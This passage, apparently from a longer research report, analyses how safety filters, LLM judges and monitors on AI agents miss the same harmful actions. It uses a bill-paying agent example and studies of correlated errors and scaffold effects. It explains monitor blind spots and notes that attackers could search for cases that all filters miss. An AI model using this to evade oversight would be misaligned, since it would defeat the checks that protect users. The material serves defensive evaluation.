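Here that is 0.70 / 1.41, or 0.495, just below the 0.50 of the strong test alone. If the tests correlated at 0.30, the result would fall to 0.43, although the best weights would still give slightly more than 0.50.

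If thresholds stay fixed, adding a filter to an agent can't let more harm through from the same set of proposed actions. But developers also limit how many legitimate actions they will block. If they loosen a good filter to make room for a weak one's false alarms, the two together may catch less harm than the good filter did alone.

### Hurdles or a combined score

A hurdle reduces each score to a pass or a fail, so an outstanding result on one test can't make up for a slightly low result on another. With a combined score it can, but every applicant has to take every test. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a tutorial for the personnelSelectionUtility statistics package, reports that Ock and Oswald (2018) found better expected performance with combined scores and lower costs with hurdles.

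The tutorial's example has 500 applicants for 100 jobs. In the combined design, everyone takes three tests and an interview, at $1,000 per person. In the hurdle design, everyone takes the three tests, at $100 per person, and only the top quarter go on to a $900 interview, which 80% of them pass. Hires from the combined design perform 0.586 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.570 for the hurdle design, but the combined design costs $500,000 instead of $162,500. If one standard deviation of performance is worth $60,000 per hire, the hurdle design's net benefit is $237,000 higher.

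That margin is uncertain because the 0.570 comes from only 1,000 simulated hires, and its random error is larger than the difference between the designs. A rough calculation from the same inputs gives about 0.54, which would cut the hurdles' advantage to around $60,000.

Developers can run an agent's filters in sequence or combine their results into one risk score. Applying cheap rules before a slower judge saves money, but a payment that looks slightly odd to both filters could get past each one. A combined score might stop it.

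### Late stages that few runs reach

Testers can observe the skills an agent needs late in a task only in runs that reach that point. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents doing security work, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared poor at reusing information from earlier in a task. Most of this apparent weakness came from runs in which the model never reached the information it was supposed to reuse.

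Early results from *HospitalBench* (2026), which sets agents hospital chores made up of linked sub-tasks, show how few runs may be left for evaluating later stages. All 15 runs began with a guided sub-task. Eight passed the second sub-task, four passed the third, two passed the fourth, and both of those passed the fifth. The final sub-task therefore has a pass rate of 100%, but that rate is based on only two runs, and in both of them every earlier sub-task had gone well.

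Starting every run at the late stage would produce more data, but the agent would work from a starting point the tester prepared. In real use, it has to work from whatever its own earlier steps produced.

### How a mistake travels

Suppose the bill-paying agent searches for this morning's Harlow Print invoice, for $840, and the search returns last month's, for $480. The model copies $480 correctly into a transfer call. The filter allows the payment because the supplier is approved and the amount is under $1,000. The bank reports success, and the agent tells the employee that it has paid the bill. The company has now paid last month's invoice twice and hasn't paid this morning's, even though every stage after the search handled its input correctly.

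*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing an error, so the model assumed it had worked. The model then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder, and each of those commands worked. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the model tried to save its work to the repository and got an error message that there was no repository there.

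A scaffold can also make a failure look like a result. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of failed agent runs for crashes. In 25 of the 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter had blocked the coordinating model, and the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

Mistakes like these tend to start early. Zhao and colleagues collected 1,794 runs of coding agents, covering seven models in three scaffolds, and two people checked the labels for every failed run. In half of the 1,184 failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. The first visible sign of failure appeared at a median of about step 16, and a typical failed run lasted 27 steps. In 58% of the failures, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the error.

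### Multiplying the success rates of steps

In the simplest model of a long task, an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 20-step task in 82% of attempts, compared with 36% for an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time.

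In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a task can have before its success rate falls to s. The number is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy of each step. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that is barely noticeable in a test of single steps can therefore make a large difference to success on a long task.

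Multiplying sub-task pass rates together can give a prediction far from the share of whole tasks an agent completes. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 hospital office tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment, with 1,698 separately scored sub-tasks, or about 12.6 per task. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, passed 78.4% of the sub-tasks. Raising 0.784 to the power of 12.6 predicts that it would complete about 5% of the tasks, but it completed 36.3%. In another of the benchmark's settings, an agent passed 89.7% of sub-tasks and completed 51.9% of tasks, when the predicted figure was about 25%.

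Much of this gap may come from failures clustering in the same tasks. If an agent attempts ten tasks of ten sub-tasks each and fails 20 sub-tasks in total, it passes 80% of sub-tasks. It completes eight tasks if all the failures fall in the other two, but none if every task contains two failures. An 80% sub-task pass rate is therefore compatible with a task completion rate anywhere from 0% to 80%.

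GPT-5.4 had the highest sub-task pass rate, at 82.8%, but the Claude agent completed the most tasks, so sub-task scores ranked the agents differently from task completion. Bedi and colleagues count a task as complete only if every sub-task passes, because a single omission can invalidate a whole submission.

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested both components and whole programs on the same 57 problems, each of which involves writing a program to reconstruct an image from scientific measurements. In one test, seven models wrote a plan. In another, they received an expert-approved plan and wrote individual functions, which were checked using data from a working program. In the last, they wrote the whole program, so each function had to work with the output of the model's own earlier code. The whole program passed in 5 of the 7 cases where the plan and the functions were both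 right, and in 3 of the 22 where both were wrong. The component results were clearly informative, but there were exceptions in both directions, and the counts are too small to give reliable rates.

### Agents recover from some errors

Multiplying success rates also underestimates overall success when agents correct their mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents succeeded in 34% of all runs, and 71% of those successful runs contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. If every error had been fatal, the success rate would have been about 10%.

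Even a moderate ability to recover from errors greatly raises an agent's chance of completing a long task. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of steps end in a fatal error. Its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%, the same as for an agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs nothing. A test of single steps would not reveal this, because it ends before the agent can notice a mistake.

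Successful and failed runs in the coding study showed signs of error about equally often (74% and 72%). But before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one of these signs in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of systems that use several agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven. When agents did change course, they usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief. No response fully removed the error. A language model did the labelling, and no human checked it. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch errors in runs that succeed.

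### Errors left in the context cause more errors

An agent's earlier outputs usually become part of its later prompts. Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes in that history make new mistakes more likely. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

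When the researchers tested the skills separately, the models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, even over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total without the lookup, and combining the lookup with the running total was much harder. Near-perfect scores on the two component tests would therefore have been little help in predicting performance on the combined task.

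To separate the effect of past mistakes from that of a longer prompt, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong answers. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model had properly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

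These extra errors matter when an agent could have recovered from the first one, because each is another mistake to find and fix. They make no difference if the first error has already ruined the task. The agent that errs on 5% of steps and repairs four out of five errors has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps. If its error rate rises to 20% after its first mistake, that chance drops to 69%.

A single wrong value can also persist without causing any new kind of mistake. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the small model Qwen3-8B process a long series of records and number each one. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it, so its earlier accuracy had shown only that it could add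 one to its last answer. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

Agents using real tools show signs of the same thing. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Lee called a tool call off-path if most successful runs on that task did not use the tool. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path too. Lee interprets this as one deviation causing another, but a shared cause is also possible. For example, if a service is down, an agent may need several unusual calls in a row to get around it.

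In Lee's data, successful and failed runs did not clearly differ in their choice of tools until three-quarters of the way through. This finding and the early errors in the coding study can both be true, because a measure of tool choice would not have detected some of those errors. The agent that built its website in the wrong folder, for example, was using normal tools for the job.

Models that reason at length before answering may be much less vulnerable to their own past errors. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, which may explain the result. Serval's model had its reasoning turned off.

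Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), agents write code for simulated 3D scenes. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, though its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. A constant error rate per step could also produce this kind of decline, so the decline isn't evidence that earlier errors caused later ones.

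Ignoring earlier answers works for a running total because the model can add up the numbers again. It would not have fixed the website, because the misplaced pages were on the computer's disk as well as in the prompt.

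## Why several filters can miss the same cases

Two parts of an agent can fail on the same case even when neither causes the other's mistake. Developers add a filter to catch what the other parts miss, so its value depends on how often it misses the same cases as those parts.

The bill-paying agent received 10,000 harmful requests. Its model went along with 1,000 of them, its filter had a 90% catch rate, and multiplying the miss rates predicted that 100 would get through. Suppose the filter actually catches only 600 of those 1,000, so 400 get through. Testers who ran the filter on all 10,000 requests could still measure a catch rate of 90%:

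| | Filter catches | Filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model declines | 8,400 | 600 | 9,000 |
| Model goes along | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The filter catches 93% of the requests that the model declines anyway, but only 60% of the requests that the model doesn't decline, where the company needs the filter. Testing the filter alone gives the average of these two rates.

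### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every filter lets through. For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The first term is the multiplication rule, and the second corrects it for overlap. If we treat the model as the first filter, both miss rates are 0.10 and the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A joint miss rate of 0.04 therefore means a correlation of 0.33.

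Even a weak correlation between two filters' misses can greatly increase the number of harmful cases that get past both, especially when each filter has a low miss rate. At ρ = 0.1, two filters with 10% miss rates let through 190 of 10,000 harmful cases, compared with 100 if their misses were independent. Two filters with 1% miss rates let through about 11 instead of 1.

### An experiment with 27 programs

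Software engineers met this problem long before AI agents. In N-version programming, several people each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at once. The method was expensive, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models make many versions cheap to produce.

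*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

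Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, while we would expect about 127 from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the shared faults didn't come from one university's teaching. Programs that shared a fault didn't always fail on the same tests. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

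Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and most of their programmers had little professional experience. They also didn't conclude that extra versions are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the later research in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and took a similar view. Different versions can be expected to improve reliability, but nobody can assume they fail independently, and measuring how much they help is hard.

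### Shared difficulty and shared construction

One explanation for the overlap is that some cases are hard. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Another explanation is that the programmers had something in common, such as a misconception about geometry. Testing may also have removed the one-off mistakes and left the common ones. The researchers doubted that the specification caused the overlap, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

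Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 that difficulty alone can make separately written programs fail together. Call the difficulty of a case the chance that a newly written program would fail on it. The chance that two such programs both fail on that case is the square of its difficulty. Averaged over all cases, this gives

joint failure rate = p² + variance of the difficulty

where p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so in practice the programs will fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if their authors never meet. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs made by different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, and they showed that using different methods makes joint failure less likely.

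Differences in difficulty could fully account for the 400 harmful payments. Suppose 2,500 of the requests are hard, and the model and the filter each miss 40% of these but none of the others. Each then misses 1,000 requests. If their misses on the hard requests are independent, both miss 2,500 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 400.

The agent and the filter could produce the same numbers because they were built in similar ways. Suppose the filter is a judge that uses the agent's own base model, and both always miss the same 357 requests as a result. Each also misses 6.67% of the remaining requests, independently of the other. Each again misses 1,000 requests in total, including 400 that both miss.

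The developer would want to know which explanation is right, because building the filter on a different model might remove the blind spot but wouldn't help with requests that are hard for every model. Counting the misses can't settle this, because the count would be the same under either explanation. A researcher needs a separate measure of how hard each request is, and the obvious one is how often other models get it wrong. But if those models have the same blind spot, the requests in it will also look hard by this measure.

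### One set of rules and four judges

Yang measured this overlap by comparing which of the 560 dangerous actions the text-matching rules and each of the four judges missed. The rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would overlap on 1.4% of the actions, and the actual overlap was 1.3%, or 7 actions. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the expected overlap was 1.1%, but the actual overlap was 5.2%, or 29 actions. The formula above gives a correlation of 0.43 for these two judges.

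Yang expresses results like these in multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of independent filters that would produce the same joint miss rate. If g is the geometric mean of the filters' own miss rates, the number is

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the bill-paying agent, that is ln(0.04) / ln(0.10), or about 1.4. Its two components, the model and the filter, are together equivalent to only about 1.4 independent filters.

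The table gives Yang's results when a referral to a human counts as a miss.

| Filters used together | Dangerous actions that all of them missed (of 560) | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rules combined with any one judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. But text-matching rules aren't a good filter in general. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in the collection they weren't written for. If two filters' misses are independent, one that misses half the cases will still let through about half of what the other misses.

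The measure can also overstate the benefit of combining filters of very different quality. If one filter misses 5% of cases and the other misses 50%, including all of those, the second adds nothing, but the formula still gives 1.6 layers. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each combination. For the pairs in the table that combine rules with a judge, that value is at most 1.09, so differences in quality don't explain their high scores.

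Yang detected no correlation between the rules and any judge, but a separate test designed to confirm independence did not confirm it, partly because there were few joint misses. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the far lower failure rates that life-critical software needs.

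Mixing rules and judges also helped less on another team's collection, where every filter missed most of the 558 cases that Yang analysed. There, the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, although pairs of judges still overlapped more.

In these tests, nobody was trying to beat the filters. An attacker who learned how they work could search for cases that all of them miss, and the overlap on ordinary cases would then be a poor guide to the overlap under attack. Yang also assumed that the agent was already compromised and tested only the filters, so the study doesn't measure the overlap that the bill-paying agent depends on, between the cases a model refuses and the cases a filter catches.

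### A better filter that adds nothing

Yang also tried adding an extra pack of rules, which cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. That would look like clear progress in a component evaluation. But when Yang added the improved rules to each possible set of three judges, the rules caught exactly the same additional cases as the old ones had. All four judges had already caught nearly all the dangerous actions that the new rules caught.

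The same thing could happen to the bill-paying agent. Suppose its developers cut the filter's misses from 1,000 to 500, but the model would have declined all the newly caught requests anyway. The filter's catch rate rises from 90% to 95%, but 400 harmful payments still get through.

A poor filter can also be more useful than its own score suggests. A list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions, but it caught some that sets of three judges had let through. Added up over the four possible sets, the list caught nine such cases, the original rules caught 86, and a fourth judge caught 22.

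These counts treat a referral to a human as a miss. If referrals count as catches, the rules' lead over a fourth judge shrinks to 31 against 21. Most of the change comes from the judge that referred 47 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 9.8% when referrals count as misses, only slightly better than the next best judge's. The rate falls to 1.4% when they count as catches, far better than any other judge's. Changing the counting rule altered five of Yang's conclusions, and in all five, counting referrals as catches made this judge look better.

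Yang had no data on human reviewers and so reported every result both ways. A developer who knows that nobody will read the referrals should count them as misses if the action goes ahead anyway. Blocking the action until someone reads the referral prevents the harm, but it also blocks legitimate payments in the same queue.

### Whether judges from different companies help

Judges from different companies may still miss the same cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

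After adjusting for other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also caused problems in testing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

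These percentages describe which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, so they aren't joint miss rates. A filter that only allows or blocks has just one way to miss. Two studies from 2026 measured how often judges are wrong on the same items, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard statistical formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

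k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives about 2.2 votes for Kohli's nine judges. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6 votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

Effective votes measure how much extra judges improve a group's average verdict, while Yang's layers measure how often every filter fails at once. At the bill-paying agent's correlation of 0.33, its two parts count as 1.5 effective votes but 1.4 layers.

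Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth only about 3.5 independent votes. More accurate judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

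The studies have mixed results on whether using models from different providers helps. In Kohli's main test, the correlation between judges' errors was slightly higher, by 0.047, when the judges came from the same provider. The difference grew to 0.109 when the judges compared responses. Hossain and colleagues found no such increase among leading models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.40 within a provider and 0.42 across providers. Yang also found no advantage from using different providers when the comparison included only judges with reliable records of which model had answered.

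Kohli had only two pairs of judges from the same developer, and Hossain and colleagues had three, all from Google, so neither study measures the gap precisely. Kim and colleagues' much larger sample suggests that sharing a provider has a real but small effect. In all of the studies, judges from different providers still shared many of their errors.

Combining models of different capability helped more in Hossain and colleagues' data. The errors of the leading models and the small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Six leading judges were worth 1.9 votes, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three leading models from different providers was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%, because the small judges made many more mistakes.

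Estimates of how much of the overlap comes from shared difficulty also vary widely. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and found that it explained about 7% of the judges' shortfall from independence. Yang measured it by the errors of other filters, and found that it explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which filters were included and how referrals were counted. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the errors of the small judges, the correlation among the leading judges barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The studies also used different tasks, but Yang's range comes from a single set of actions, so the choice of measure clearly has a large effect.

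A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which pick from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each, without writing any text. They collected 84 errors that one of these models, Jev, had made with high confidence, and checked three ordinary judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

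Some of these may not be real errors. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and the people who wrote those labels may have followed conventions that the judges weren't given. Still, the overlap limits how much a cheap first judge can improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the effect of letting Jev decide the cases it was confident about and passing the rest to one of the cheaper ordinary judges. This often saved more than half the cost, but accuracy never rose more than 2.7 percentage points above that of the best single judge, even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight.

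### More filters stop more legitimate actions

A harmful payment gets through only if every filter misses it, but a single filter can stop a legitimate one. Adding a filter therefore can't reduce the number of false alarms if the other filters stay the same, and will usually increase it. If two filters have false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, the share of legitimate actions that at least one of them stops is

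f₁ + f₂ − the share that both stop

Five independent filters that each stop 2% of legitimate payments will together stop 9.6%. Even a single filter that stops 2% of legitimate tool calls, independently each time, will stop at least one call in 33% of tasks that require 20 such calls.

Yang's three judges from one vendor show the trade-off between catching dangerous actions and wrongly stopping legitimate ones. Counting referrals as catches, one judge alone missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly stopped 16 of the 379 legitimate ones. Adding the other two reduced the misses to 26. The three judges separately stopped 16, 4 and 18 legitimate actions, so together they stopped between 18 and 38, depending on how much their errors overlapped.

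Those totals can change a lot. An older version of one judge stopped 6 legitimate actions in Yang's archived results but 76 when Yang reran what was recorded as the same version under different conditions. Any combination that included this judge in the second run would have stopped at least 20% of legitimate actions, however good the other judges were.

Developers can reduce false alarms by blocking an action only when several filters flag it, but this lets more harmful actions through. The table shows the effect for three independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful payments and flag 2% of legitimate ones.

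| Block a payment if | Harmful payments let through | Legitimate payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any filter objects | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two object | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

When any single objection blocks a payment, filters that make the same mistakes let more harm through than filters with independent mistakes, but they stop fewer legitimate payments in total. For the bill-paying agent, independent mistakes would stop 298 legitimate payments in 10,000. The total falls to 200 if the 2% of legitimate payments that its filter wrongly blocks include everything that its model wrongly refuses.

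Filters with overlapping false alarms wrongly flag the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a different model, about 20% got none. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because the applicants were a poor fit for the job. But if one company's filter flags a customer's legitimate payment, many other companies' filters could flag that customer too.

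In a second simulation, where each employer hired one person and each applicant could take only one job, shared judgments had some benefits. Applicants who found work got jobs they preferred more when all the employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The number of applications a person could send also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled the chance of a job when employers shared a model, but multiplied it by seven when they chose at random. Employers did worst with a single shared model and best with the newest model from each company. Those models shared more errors than a random selection would have, but they were more accurate.

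## How the scaffold changes a model's measured behaviour

A base model responds to the text the scaffold sends it, so two products built on the same model can behave differently. A component evaluation usually sends each question in a single call with short standing instructions. An agent's scaffold can change the instructions, the answer format, the available context and how the task is divided.

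The bill-paying agent's scaffold adds standing instructions, asks the model for a transfer call instead of a sentence, and may replace the invoice with a summary. It could also split the job between two model calls, one that reads the invoice and another that writes the transfer without ever seeing the invoice.

### The same questions in four setups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much these changes affect safety scores. The study used six models from different companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered questions from four benchmarks:

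- **BBQ** (800 questions) tests for social bias. Each question is about people in a short passage, and when the passage doesn't contain the answer, the model should say so.
- **TruthfulQA** (817 questions) covers common misconceptions.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench** (500 requests, counted as one benchmark) mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. The model should refuse only the harmful ones.
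- **The sycophancy set** (500 questions) tests whether a model tells people what they want to hear. The person asking describes their own views, and the model passes if it doesn't simply pick the matching answer.

All of these except XSTest and OR-Bench are multiple-choice. The models answered through a direct call and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model can alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model divides the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a "reducer" call combines the answers.

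This produced 60,112 scored answers. The sycophancy results cover only five models, because an older version of Gemini had answered those questions by mistake. With a direct call, 75.9% of all answers were safe. The table gives the change from that setup in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
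| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference likely to affect a decision about deployment. Gringras then used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a larger difference, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. ReAct and the critic both passed this test on the combined score. Map-reduce clearly failed it and produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

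In the critic's combined score, a loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA largely cancel out. Only four of the 12 single-benchmark results passed the equivalence test. ReAct's small effect also has limited meaning, because the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt itself, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that reads email and moves money.

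### How map-reduce lost the answer options

A BBQ question contains a passage, a question about two people and three possible answers, one of which is that the passage doesn't say. The call that divides the question receives all of this. It might write one sub-question about the relevant facts in the passage and another asking for an answer. Each worker receives only its own sub-question, which may leave out the "passage doesn't say" option, so the worker may name one of the people. The reducer receives the original question and its options, but it also receives the workers' answers.

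Gringras recorded the calls in 150 map-reduce runs, some of them on questions that had no answer options. Options appeared in the input to 75 of the dividing calls and 75 of the reducer calls, but in only 8 of the 423 worker calls. Keywords from the standing instructions appeared in every worker call, so a developer who checked only whether the safety instructions reached the workers would have found nothing wrong.

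Gringras tested whether the missing options caused the loss by adding them to every worker's prompt, with a note to take them into account. Five models answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with these prompts.

| Model | Safe with a direct call (of 200) | Safe with map-reduce | Safe with map-reduce and options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
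| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the five models lost 173 safe answers and recovered 103 (about 60%). The missing options probably explain much of the loss on these two benchmarks, though the added note may also have helped the models recover. Something else must explain Llama 4's loss.

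The extra reasoning doesn't seem to cause the drop in scores under map-reduce. When models reasoned at length without dividing the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions. Gringras also tested the map-reduce chain from LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, in which the workers see the original question. With that chain, scores fell 4 points on 50 BBQ questions, compared with 28 points for the version that hid the question.

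### Changes in behaviour and changes in the test

People rarely attach multiple-choice options to the requests they give an agent. The 7.3-point loss holds for these models on these benchmarks, but it can't be used to predict how much more harm a map-reduce agent would do. A lower score can mean that the system behaves worse, that the test no longer measures the same thing, or both.

Changing the format of a question can change a safety score even when the model and the topic stay the same. Gringras asked five models 220 questions, both with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 76.2%. The format also changed which model looked best on sycophancy. With options, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.1%. Without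 them, Opus 4.6 led with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

Part of these gaps may come from the scoring, because a program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice format and a judge graded free text in the open-ended one. Removing the answer options also can't fully explain why map-reduce lowered scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, since removing them from the whole test raised those scores. The problem may be the mixture of formats, because the workers answer open questions and the reducer then has to turn their answers into a multiple-choice answer.

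Scoring rules can also create an apparent scaffold effect. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's map-reduce answers contained no readable choice, and the main analysis counted these as unsafe. Excluding these answers reduces the model's loss from 14.7 points to 10.7. For Gemini 3 Pro in the ReAct scaffold, the same change turns a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 0.6.

A scoring error in a side test had a much larger effect. The scoring program looked for a capital letter as the model's answer, so when a response began "I can determine that", it recorded "I" as the choice. Two agent toolkits appeared to differ by 48 points on a test of factual knowledge, but fixing the error cut the gap to 15. Gringras found the mistake by reading the raw responses, after the usual statistical checks had missed it.

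The critic scaffold is a better example of a real change in behaviour, because the answer options stayed visible throughout. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those where it didn't.

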